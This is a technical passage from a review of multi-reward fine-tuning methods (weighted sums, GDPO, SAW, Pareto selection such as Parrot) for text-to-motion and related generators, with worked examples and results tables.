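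Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 40,000 iterations with batches of 32. If every batch contained new motions, that would require 1.28 million scores, more than any team could pay people to provide during training. A fixed model can supply these scores, and it gives the same motion the same score every time. It is also differentiable, so it works with back-propagation as well as with PPO.

MotionCritic has no information about the prompt, so it gives a graceful walk the same score whether the prompt asked for a walk or a kick. It could also penalise a correct motion for "a man stumbles", because the annotators had instructions to reject bodies that tilt until they lose balance. Missing objects already cause a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues scored recordings from AMASS, the lowest scores often went to motions that seemed to defy gravity, mostly because the person was interacting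 with an object that the data left out. For example, someone sitting on a chair looks wrong when the data doesn't include the chair.

The annotators' judgements also covered only 2.5-second clips, whereas HumanML3D motions last up to ten seconds. MotionCritic can score longer motions, but Wang and colleagues found that it worked best at 60 frames. MotionCritic also takes joint rotations as input, while Liu and colleagues' generator produces joint coordinates, so they trained a small network to convert the coordinates into rotations. An error in that conversion can change the reward even when the motion itself is fine.

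Finally, MotionCritic learned from the typical defects of Tevet and colleagues' 2022 model. A newer generator may produce fewer of those defects and more of others. Fine-tuning can also push a generator towards motions unlike any the annotators judged, and finding out what people think of those requires new human judgments.

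## What happens when the rewards are added with fixed weights?

The simplest way to turn several rewards into one number is to choose a weight for each reward, multiply, and add the results:

$$r(x,c)=w_1r_1(x,c)+w_2r_2(x,c)+\dots+w_nr_n(x,c)$$

The weighted sum is a single number, so fine-tuning can proceed as if there were only one reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that this is by far the most popular way to combine objectives in reinforcement learning. The sum also ranks motion A, which scored 0.9 for text adherence and 0.4 for motion quality, against motion B, which scored 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.5 each, B ranks higher, with 0.70 to A's 0.65. A ranks higher if the weight on text adherence exceeds about 0.57.

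*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. If each mineral has a market price per kilo, a weighted sum is exactly right, because weighting each amount by its price gives the total value of what was mined. Foot sliding has no market price, so people fine-tuning a generator have to guess its weight or find one by trial and error.

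### Equal weights, unequal influence

Rewards come in different units, which makes the weights hard to choose. Suppose the policy generates four motions for one prompt. Their text scores differ by tenths and their quality scores by tens, so the quality scores have a hundred times the spread. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the two scores are added with equal weights.

| Motion | Text | Quality | Sum | Advantage | Advantage from quality alone |
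|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 10.90 | −1.33 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 40 | 40.80 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 20 | 20.70 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 30 | 30.60 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Motion 1 matches the prompt best, yet it gets the lowest advantage. Dropping the text reward would change the advantages by only about 0.01. Giving the quality reward a weight of 0.01 would put the two rewards on the same scale, with sums of 1.00, 1.20, 0.90 and 0.90 and advantages of 0, 1.63, −0.82 and −0.82. So a weight of 0.01 can mean that someone considers quality unimportant, or only that the quality score is on a larger scale.

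In GRPO, a reward's influence depends on how much its scores vary among motions for the same prompt. A reward that can run from 0 to 1,000 but gives every motion for a prompt a score of 900 has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. With back-propagation, which uses no groups, a reward's influence depends on how steeply its score changes when the motion changes slightly. In both cases, the range reported in a paper is a poor guide to a reward's influence. That influence also shifts during training. Once nearly all motions have steady feet, a foot-sliding reward barely varies, so a weight that suited the start of training no longer has the same effect.

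### Can a weighted sum miss a good compromise?

A standard objection to weighted sums is that some compromises never score highest, whatever the weights. Suppose there are three options, with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their scores are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the third option never scores highest. The 2014 survey makes the same point with its mining example. The owner may prefer a site with both minerals to serve different clients, but if that site is poorer overall, no pair of mineral prices gives it the highest total value.

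The reply is that a policy doesn't have to commit to one option. If it picks each of the first two half the time, its average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.4, 0.4) on both counts. The third option is on the Pareto front of single options, but not on the Pareto front of policies. The argument works in general because expected reward is linear. If a policy follows $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, then its vector of expected rewards is

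$$J=\alpha J(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)J(\pi_2)$$

So whenever two reward vectors are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is achievable too, which means the achievable region is convex. Every point on its Pareto front therefore has a straight line through it (or a flat surface, with more than two rewards) that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a set of weights for which no policy has a higher weighted sum of rewards than the policy at that point.

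This result is well established. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, credit a version of it to a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues, and *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) cites work from 2009 for the idea of building every such policy by mixing. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the achievable region as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Every set of weights has a best policy at one of the corners, and mixing the corner policies gives every other point on the front.

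These corners can make it hard to control the resulting policy through the weights, though. With weights of 0.5 each in the three-option example, the policy that always picks the first option scores 0.5, and so does every mixture of the first two. The even mixture is one of the best policies, but it scores no higher than the lopsided ones. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always picks the first option, so a tiny change in the weights can swing the result from one extreme to the other. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that weights sometimes give poor control over which policy comes out, even when random policies are allowed.

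The KL penalty replaces this jump with a smooth change in the balance as the weights vary, although the change is still fast. Suppose the three options are equally likely under the reference model and $\beta=0.1$. By the formula for the best policy, equal weights give the options probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and average rewards of about (0.48, 0.48). Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and average rewards of about (0.83, 0.15).

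So the objection fails for expected reward with an unrestricted policy. But a user of a text-to-motion generator usually sees one clip at a time. If half the clips follow the prompt but move terribly, and the other half move beautifully but do the wrong thing, no clip is usable, whatever the average scores. A clip that scores 0.4 on both prompt-following and movement quality might be usable.

A different formula can favour such a clip. If the reward is the smaller of the two scores, the three options get 0, 0 and 0.4, and the third one wins. Qiu and colleagues recommend a related formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which looks at the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The 2014 survey writes it as

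$$\psi=-\max_i w_i\,|p_i-V_i|-\epsilon\sum_i w_i\,|p_i-V_i|$$

where $p$ is the ideal point, $V$ is the vector of rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each extreme option and 0.3 for the compromise, so the compromise wins. Applied to averages instead of single clips, the formula ranks the even mixture, with a shortfall of 0.25, above both.

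The result therefore depends on whether the program applies such a formula before or after averaging. The survey illustrates this with rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) on two successive steps and an ideal of (3, 3). Their total matches the ideal and scores 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. A text-to-motion generator that gets its rewards once, for the finished clip, avoids this complication within a clip. The designer can train on the minimum of each clip's rewards. But a minimum is just as sensitive to units as a sum, since a reward measured in hundreds will never be the smaller one.

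The objection also holds when the policy can't mix freely. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which weighted sums miss some of the best policies when policies must be deterministic. Text-to-motion generators sample at random, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent every mixture. Training also moves the network in small steps from its starting point, so it may never reach the best policy for the chosen reward weights.

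### Fixed weights in text-to-motion generation

In *MotionRFT*, Tan and colleagues use a fixed weighted sum of four terms. Three come from their reward model, MotionReward, which scores text match (weight 1), human preference (0.002) and authenticity (0.002). The fourth (weight 1) measures how similar the motion is to the output of the frozen original model, to discourage reward hacking.

The two small weights may partly offset the larger scales of the rewards they multiply. In the earlier fine-tuning run with MotionCritic, the average preference score ranged from −1.64 to 3.45. But if MotionReward's preference scores varied as much, a weight of 0.002 would shrink that difference to about 0.01, while the cosine similarity behind the text reward can vary by up to 2. So text match and similarity to the original model probably influenced the fine-tuning most. The appendix contains only proofs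 and no tests of other weights, so it is unclear how much the two small terms contributed.

Tan and colleagues call their step-by-step training method EasyTune. They ran it first with a single-task reward from ReAlign, an earlier text–motion model, and then with the four-term reward. The table shows the results on HumanML3D for MLD, a diffusion model that works on compressed motions.

| Version of MLD | Top-1 R-Precision | FID |
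|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.504 | 0.450 |
| Single-task reward | 0.581 | 0.132 |
| Four weighted terms, new schedule | 0.593 | 0.101 |

The largest improvement in FID came from the single-task reward, so raising text match and improving motion quality did not conflict here. This is plausible because MLD has a lot of room for improvement. A conflict is more likely once a generator is close to the Pareto front and can no longer improve on both.

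The extra rewards alone may not explain the further drop from 0.132 to 0.101, because the second run also selected denoising steps for training differently. The first run drew steps at random, while the second used a window of 10 out of 50 steps, which moved from the noisiest steps to the cleanest over the first 40% of training and then stayed there. The second run also used a different encoder for the text reward. A run with the new schedule and the old reward would have separated these effects.

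The combined changes did help consistently. In a second comparison, Tan and colleagues scored a one-step prediction of the finished motion instead of the noisy motion, and the second recipe beat the first on all six diffusion generators they tested. FID fell from 0.194 to 0.137 for MLD, from 0.411 to 0.358 for the model of Tevet and colleagues, and from 0.109 to 0.084 for ACMDM, which generates joint coordinates. Top-1 R-Precision for *HY-Motion 1.0* rose from 0.563 to 0.634 under a separately trained evaluator.

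How a reward reaches the generator also affects the results. On MLD, EasyTune reached an FID of 0.132, while other back-propagation methods reached between 0.195 and 0.313. EasyTune took 1.47 seconds per update, about three to four times faster than the others. Tan and colleagues asked five people to judge each motion for the first 100 test prompts, and the fine-tuned model beat the original on text match, motion fidelity and coherence over time. During training with the four-term reward, the preference score rose and the authenticity score stayed about level. It's hard to know whether the preference term caused that rise without a run that sets its weight to zero.

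Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-UniMo*, add three rewards without weights. Their generator is a language model with 3 billion parameters and about 64,000 extra tokens for motion. One version writes a description of the movement, called a chain of thought, before it produces the motion tokens. The format reward is 0.5 if the output follows the required template and 0 otherwise. The other two rewards are cosine similarities, one between the generated and recorded motions and one between the generated motion and the text. They trained with GRPO in groups of six, and also trained with each reward left out in turn. The table shows their results on MotionMillion, a dataset with over 2,000 hours of movement. FID values on this dataset are not comparable with those on HumanML3D.

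| Rewards added | Top-1, no reasoning | FID, no reasoning | Top-1, reasoning | FID, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.786 | 10.909 | 0.782 | 11.159 |
| Recording and text | 0.809 | 10.440 | 0.850 | 19.208 |
| Recording and format | 0.807 | 10.623 | 0.808 | 20.487 |
| Text and format | 0.797 | 10.672 | 0.850 | 21.147 |
| All three | 0.814 | 10.526 | 0.860 | 17.353 |

In the version of the model without reasoning, adding all three rewards slightly improved both R-Precision and FID. In the version with reasoning, the same sum raised R-Precision much more but made FID worse by more than half.

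Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to choose motions that fit the prompt instead of reproducing the overall mix in the dataset. They had Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, rate videos of the motions from 0 to 5 for physical plausibility, and the version with reasoning scored 3.281, against 3.189 without it. So the rise in FID may reflect a different mix of motions more than worse movement. But the weighted sum of rewards also contains no direct measure of physical quality. Its closest term is similarity to the recording, which depends on an encoder's embedding of the whole clip.

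With plain addition, the format reward's influence also depends on whether every output follows the template. When all six do, it adds 0.5 to each and doesn't change their advantages. When one breaks the template and the other rewards are nearly equal, that output gets an advantage of about −2.2 and the other five get about 0.45 each. A difference of 0.02 in cosine similarity among those five then changes their advantages by only about 0.1. For the reverse task of describing a motion in words, Wang, Liu and colleagues doubled the caption reward to make the total reward similar in size across the two tasks.

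### Normalising each reward first

Instead of finding such weights by hand, one can let the training program rescale the rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do this for language models. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the sum within each group. GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds:

$$A_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)},\qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

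Here $k$ stands for the reward and $j$ for the sample. A final step normalises the totals across the whole batch, so that adding another reward doesn't make the updates larger. In the example with four motions, GDPO gives totals of 0, 1.79, −0.89 and −0.89 before that step. These are in the same proportions as the advantages with the hand-picked weight of 0.01, but GDPO produces them without anyone having to pick that weight.

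Liu, Dong and colleagues concentrate on another benefit, which appears even when all the rewards have the same units. Take two yes-or-no rewards and two samples. Apart from swapping the samples or the rewards, the possible cases are these:

| Rewards of sample 1 | Rewards of sample 2 | Sums | Advantages if one normalises the sum | Advantages if one normalises each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
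| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The values are 0.71 instead of 1 because this version of the standard deviation divides by the number of samples minus one.)

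Normalising the sum of the rewards leaves only two distinct sets of advantages, one of zeros and one of ±0.71, so a sample that scores higher than the other on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on only one. Normalising each reward first leaves three sets, and scoring higher on both rewards gives twice the advantage of scoring higher on one. The difference between the two methods grows with more samples or more rewards.

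However, GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that it yields non-zero advantages when three samples score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, where every sum is 1. Each reward does give non-zero advantages separately, but the two sets are equal and opposite, so they cancel out at equal weights. With two equally weighted rewards, this happens whenever all the sums in a group are equal.

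They compared the two methods on calling software tools, mathematics and programming. The tool-calling rewards were a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results as percentages. AIME is a set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Measure | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
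|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO did better on both goals in all three cases. The tool-calling figures are more convincing because they are averages over five training runs. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other mathematics tests, such as MATH, where the 7B model scored 94.1% with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO. With three programming rewards (for passing tests, length and absence of bugs), the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

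A simpler option is to keep the sum but stop dividing by its standard deviation. In the two-sample example, this distinguishes earning both rewards from earning only one. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues tried it on tool calling, the model never learned the format, and 0% of its answers were correctly formatted.

Image captioning is closer to motion generation, because the rewards are continuous scores. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image-captioning model with rewards for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. They compared normalising each reward separately with normalising the sum, and also tested removing individual rewards. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps a reader answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

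| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| All rewards, each normalised | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| All rewards, sum normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Without correctness | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 |
| Without writing quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 |

Normalising the sum left the model worse than before fine-tuning on all three tests, DCScore, CaptionQA and CapArena. Dropping the writing reward improved DCScore and CaptionQA, but CapArena fell sharply and the captions became almost twice as long as with all the rewards. The writing reward would have seemed harmful if only DCScore and CaptionQA had been measured.

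As Ye and colleagues argue, a sum hides trade-offs because training treats any two samples with the same total identically. This equal treatment is also the purpose of a weighted sum, which trades one reward for another at a fixed rate. Within a group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, but its weights are $w_k/\mathrm{std}(r_k)$, so the rate of exchange changes from prompt to prompt. A sample that dominates another still gets the higher total, but it is impossible to predict how much motion quality the training will give up for a given gain in text adherence.

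### When weights do not set priorities

Even after normalisation, a larger weight doesn't guarantee that the model prioritises that reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues kept the weight on correct answers at 1 for the 7B model and found that cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. Writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a competition problem, so even a modest reward for brevity taught the model to write shorter answers. With equal weights, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first.

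Their solution is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=\begin{cases}r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the mathematics task, an answer now earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With this condition, the 7B model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, up from 53.1% and above the original model's 55.4%, but its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the reward weights also had a more predictable effect.

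Ye and colleagues similarly count the writing reward for a caption only if the caption is between half and twice as long as the reference. Without any rule on length, captions became shorter and DCScore was 39.0, compared with 52.0 with this condition.

The same idea could suit text-to-motion generation, where a figure that stands still can satisfy every hand-written physics penalty. If the reward for steady feet counted only above some level of text match, a figure standing still would earn no reward for steady feet when the prompt describes a kick. However, the threshold would depend on the text encoders, so their errors would affect when the reward counts.

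### When normalisation amplifies noise

GRPO can already magnify noise when all the motions in a group score alike. Normalising each reward separately creates the same problem whenever a single reward barely varies. For example, two motions might have clearly different quality scores but text scores of 0.900 and 0.901. Normalising the text scores would magnify that difference, even though it is well within the error of any encoder.

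| Motion | Text | Quality | Sum | Advantage if one normalises the sum | Advantage if one normalises each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 1.700 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.30 | 1.201 | −0.71 | 0 |

Normalising each reward separately turns the text scores into −0.71 and 0.71, the same values that scores of 0 and 1 would produce. The quality scores become 0.71 and −0.71, so the two rewards cancel. A difference of 0.001, which is probably noise, has cancelled out a difference of 0.5. Normalising the sum instead gives the sensible answer here.

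*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reverse a ranking. In an example with four samples, GDPO turns fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly saturated reward into values of 1.41, close to the 1.73 from an informative reward, and two samples swap places. The paper also constructs a case where ordinary GRPO fails. One reward is close to its maximum and fluctuates by about 0.03, while another has just begun to separate good samples from bad ones by a similar amount. Adding the two cancels the useful signal for the best sample, so a sample that scored well by chance ranks first.

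These cases become more common as training goes on, because a model learns different rewards at different speeds. In a tool-calling run that He and colleagues examined, the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose mostly after that. With GDPO, a reward that has levelled off but still varies even slightly contributes as much to the total as one the model is still learning.

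### Weights that change during training

SAW, or stage-aware dynamic weighting, recalculates the weights at every training step. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}{\mathrm{mean}(r_k)},\qquad w_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

Suppose text match has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.018, while quality has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Their coefficients of variation are 0.02 and 0.5, so the weights are about 0.04 and 0.96. With GDPO, SAW multiplies these weights by the number of rewards, which keeps the total at its usual size. For the two motions with nearly equal text scores, the advantages change from 0 and 0 to about 1.3 and −1.3, and the noise in the text scores now has almost no influence.

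He and colleagues compared SAW with dynamic reward weighting, a more compute-intensive method that Lu and colleagues published in 2025. Dynamic reward weighting computes a separate gradient (the direction in which a reward would change the model) for each reward. It then raises the weights of rewards whose gradients align with the overall direction. The table shows tool-calling accuracy in per cent for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and scores out of 20 for the smaller model's summaries of Reddit posts.

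| Method | Tool calling, 1.5B | Tool calling, 3B | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55 | 36.27 | 18.20 |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41 | 35.60 | 18.76 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53 | 36.35 | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 33.82 | 35.58 | 18.80 |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93 | 36.43 | 18.94 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02 | 36.62 | 19.07 |

SAW came first in every comparison, but the gains are small, from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points on tool calling. The scores are averages of four evaluations, which don't show how much results would vary between training runs. With the 3B model, GDPO on its own did worse than GRPO, whereas Liu, Dong and colleagues found the opposite on an earlier version of the test. The summary scores come from the same language model that supplied the training rewards, so some of that gain may reflect the model's scoring biases.

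The difference in training time is much clearer. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, because it needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each reward. The gradient-based method added between 159% and 189%.

SAW would need changes before it suited the rewards in text-to-motion generation. The coefficient of variation depends on where the scale's zero is, which is arbitrary for a preference score such as MotionCritic's. If its scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is 0.5, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 0.08. He and colleagues handle negative rewards by measuring from the lowest possible score, and suggest using the lowest score in the batch when a learned reward has no known minimum. A single motion with a very low score could then change the weights for the whole batch.

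A low coefficient also doesn't prove that the model has nothing left to learn from a reward. The foot-sliding reward in *Re$^2$MoGen* gives nearly the same score to a sliding foot as to a planted one. SAW would give that reward little weight, as if the model had almost finished learning from it, although the difference is easy to see on screen. GDPO would enlarge the difference in scores, which is right in this case but wrong for text scores of 0.900 and 0.901. The spread of the scores isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so someone has to measure how noisy each reward is, for example by checking whether people can see the differences it scores.

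## How do Pareto-based methods choose which samples to learn from?

Every weighting scheme, fixed or automatic, sets a rate at which one reward trades for another. Pareto-based methods start from comparisons that don't need this rate. If one motion scores at least as well as another on every reward and better on at least one, it dominates the other and is the better motion under any positive weights. The training program can then discard the dominated motion without weighing text adherence against the other rewards. Researchers developed this idea mainly on text-to-image models, so nearly all the evidence concerns images, though *MotionRL* has since applied it to text-to-motion generation.

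### Dropping the dominated samples

The basic method is called batch-wise Pareto selection:

1. The policy generates $N$ samples for a prompt.
2. Each of $K$ reward functions scores every sample, so each sample has a list of $K$ numbers.
3. The program compares the samples in pairs and discards every sample that another one dominates.
4. The update uses only the samples that are left.

Suppose the policy generates five new versions of the diagonal walk, with these scores:

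| Motion | Text | Quality | Preference | Total | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.80 | – |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.90 | – |
| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.60 | B |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.45 | – |
| E | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 | A and B |

The program discards C and E and keeps A, B and D. It keeps D even though D hardly follows the prompt, has the worst motion quality of the five, and has a lower total than either discarded motion. D has the highest preference score, so no other motion dominates it. If the preference model overrated D, the program keeps it because of that error.

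The method has two advantages over a weighted sum. It doesn't depend on units, since multiplying every quality score by 100 doesn't change which three motions it keeps. It also always keeps the motion that a weighted sum with positive weights would rank first, because any motion that dominated it would have a higher sum.

### From Pareto set learning to Parrot

Part of the idea comes from engineering design. *Pareto Set Learning for Expensive Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) addresses problems such as finding a material that is both strong and ductile, where each test may require a costly experiment. Earlier methods returned a limited set of good compromises. Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network that takes a weight for each objective and outputs a matching design. Each training step draws ten random sets of weights and improves the network's designs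 for them, using the Tchebycheff formula that Qiu and colleagues recommend. Statistical models fitted to earlier tests replace the real objectives during training. The program then draws 1,000 candidate designs from the network and picks a small batch for real tests, preferring those that would add most to the range of outcomes the tested designs dominate.

Lin and colleagues use batch selection to decide which designs to test next, and their network learns from the Tchebycheff formula, not from undominated samples. They also warn that the front is not guaranteed to be accurate. Their work therefore only loosely supports the claim for which *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites it, that selecting good samples within a batch can approximate Pareto optimality. *Parrot* more clearly draws on their idea of giving the model an input that specifies the desired trade-off.

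Parrot fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, with four rewards: how well the image matches the prompt, aesthetics, human preference, and sentiment (whether the image is likely to evoke positive emotions). It also includes a prompt expander, a language model that adds detail to short prompts, such as expanding "a shiba inu" to describe one in a field of flowers at sunset. Parrot trains the expander and the image model together with reinforcement learning.

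For each prompt, Parrot goes through the four rewards in turn. It puts a tag for the current reward before the expanded prompt, generates a batch of images, and compares them on all four rewards to find the undominated ones. It then makes those images more likely in proportion to their score on the tagged reward alone, and gives dominated images a reward of zero. After training, the user normally puts all four tags before the prompt.

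In the example with five motions, a batch with the text tag would give A a reward of 0.9, B 0.6 and D 0.2. E would get no reward, although it matches the text as well as B does and much better than D.

### How well Parrot works

Lee and colleagues generated 32 images for each of 1,632 test prompts and averaged the scores. They compared Parrot with Promptist, which trains only a prompt expander, and with DPOK, an earlier reinforcement learning method that they ran with equal weights on the four rewards. The table shows the main results, with text match always measured against the user's original prompt.

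| Model | Text match | Aesthetics | Preference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 | 0.325 |
| DPOK, equal weights | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| Parrot, image model only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.399 |
| Promptist | 0.145 | 0.678 | 0.276 | 0.252 | 0.338 |
| Parrot, preference reward only | 0.154 | 0.596 | 0.353 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
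| Parrot, full version | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.390 |

Parrot without its prompt expander improved on Stable Diffusion on all four measures and had the highest average score. The full version produced better-looking images, but its text match fell well below Stable Diffusion's, probably because the flowers and sunsets added by the expander take attention away from the dog. Parrot reduces this problem by giving the image model both the original and the expanded prompt at generation time, which raised text match from 0.162 to 0.167. Training the expander and the image model separately gave an average of only 0.340, so training them together helped.

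DPOK's equal-weight sum hardly changed the model. The weighted sum alone is unlikely to explain this, because even a badly balanced sum should raise at least one reward. DPOK is also a different training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Pareto selection.

Lee and colleagues also plotted training curves for Parrot and for two weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with a weight of 0.7 on aesthetics and 0.1 on each of the other three scores. All four scores rose steadily with Parrot. With the weighted sums, aesthetics rose and sentiment fell. The paper is inconsistent about the preference score, which rose according to the main text but fell according to the caption.

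For the user study, Lee and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers five images for each of 100 test prompts, one each from Stable Diffusion, DPOK, Promptist, Parrot with prompt expansion, and Parrot without it. Twenty rounds of raters picked the best image for each prompt, separately for aesthetics, preference, text match and sentiment. Parrot ranked first on all four, even though its automatic text-match score was lower than Stable Diffusion's. Either the automatic score is too low for Parrot's images, or raters find it hard to judge text match separately from beauty.

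The tags had the intended effect in a separate test with 1,000 images of animals. The text-match tag alone gave a higher text-match score, the aesthetics tag alone gave a higher aesthetics score, and using both gave scores in between. The scores with both tags were also better than those of a version trained without Pareto selection, which is the paper's most direct evidence that the selection itself matters.

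### Why more rewards make the filter weaker

With a single reward, a Pareto-based method keeps only the best sample, or several if they tie. Each extra reward gives a sample another chance to score best, so the method keeps more of them.

If two rewards are independent of each other, the expected number of non-dominated samples among $N$ is $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, which is about 2.7 for eight samples. When the samples are sorted from highest to lowest on the first reward, only those above the $i$-th sample can dominate it, so it is non-dominated if it has the highest second reward among the first $i$. The chance of that is $1/i$, and adding these chances over all $N$ samples gives $H_N$.

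The same argument extends to more rewards one at a time. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) proves a relation from which it follows that

$$M_{K+1}(N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{M_K(i)}{i},\qquad M_1(N)=1$$

where $M_K(N)$ is the expected number of survivors among $N$ samples with $K$ independent rewards. For three rewards the sum becomes

$$M_3(N)=\frac12\left[\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1i\right)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{i^2}\right]$$

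| Samples | 2 rewards | 3 rewards | 4 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| 256 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 43.7 |

With eight motions per prompt, more than half pass the Pareto filter when there are three independent rewards, and nearly three-quarters pass when there are four. Larger batches make the filter stricter but take longer to generate.

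Real rewards are rarely independent. Fewer samples are undominated when the rewards rise and fall together, and more are when they conflict. Lee and colleagues report that 20% to 30% of the images in a batch of 256 were undominated, and that the share grew slightly during training. With four independent rewards, about 17% would be undominated, so Parrot's rewards probably conflict a little. In text-to-motion generation, rewards that come from one shared encoder, like those of Tan and colleagues, may well rise and fall together, which would leave fewer samples to learn from.

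### What the selection does not guarantee

An undominated sample in a poor batch can still be far from the true Pareto front. Repeated training rounds may move the policy towards the front, since the samples kept in one round affect those generated in the next, but neither Lee and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues prove that training on undominated samples brings the policy to the front.

The selection also doesn't favor balanced samples. It keeps all three options from the earlier example, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If a policy produced only the two extremes, the filter would keep every clip, even though neither kind is usable.

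Noise can also make the filter keep a motion it should discard. Suppose a motion scores 0.1 lower than B on every reward, so B dominates it and the filter discards it. If an error in the text encoder raises its text score to 0.001 above B's, B no longer dominates it and the filter keeps it, even though it is clearly worse on the other two rewards. Normalising each reward separately has a similar weakness.

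The policy also learns less than it could from discarded samples. In ordinary GRPO with the totals as rewards, the five motions have advantages of about 0.87, 1.44, −0.29, −1.15 and −0.87, so the update makes C and E less likely. If the program sets their advantages to zero, it treats them as average, although they are the two motions that are certainly worse than another. They can still become less likely as the remaining motions become more likely, but the update doesn't directly lower their probability.

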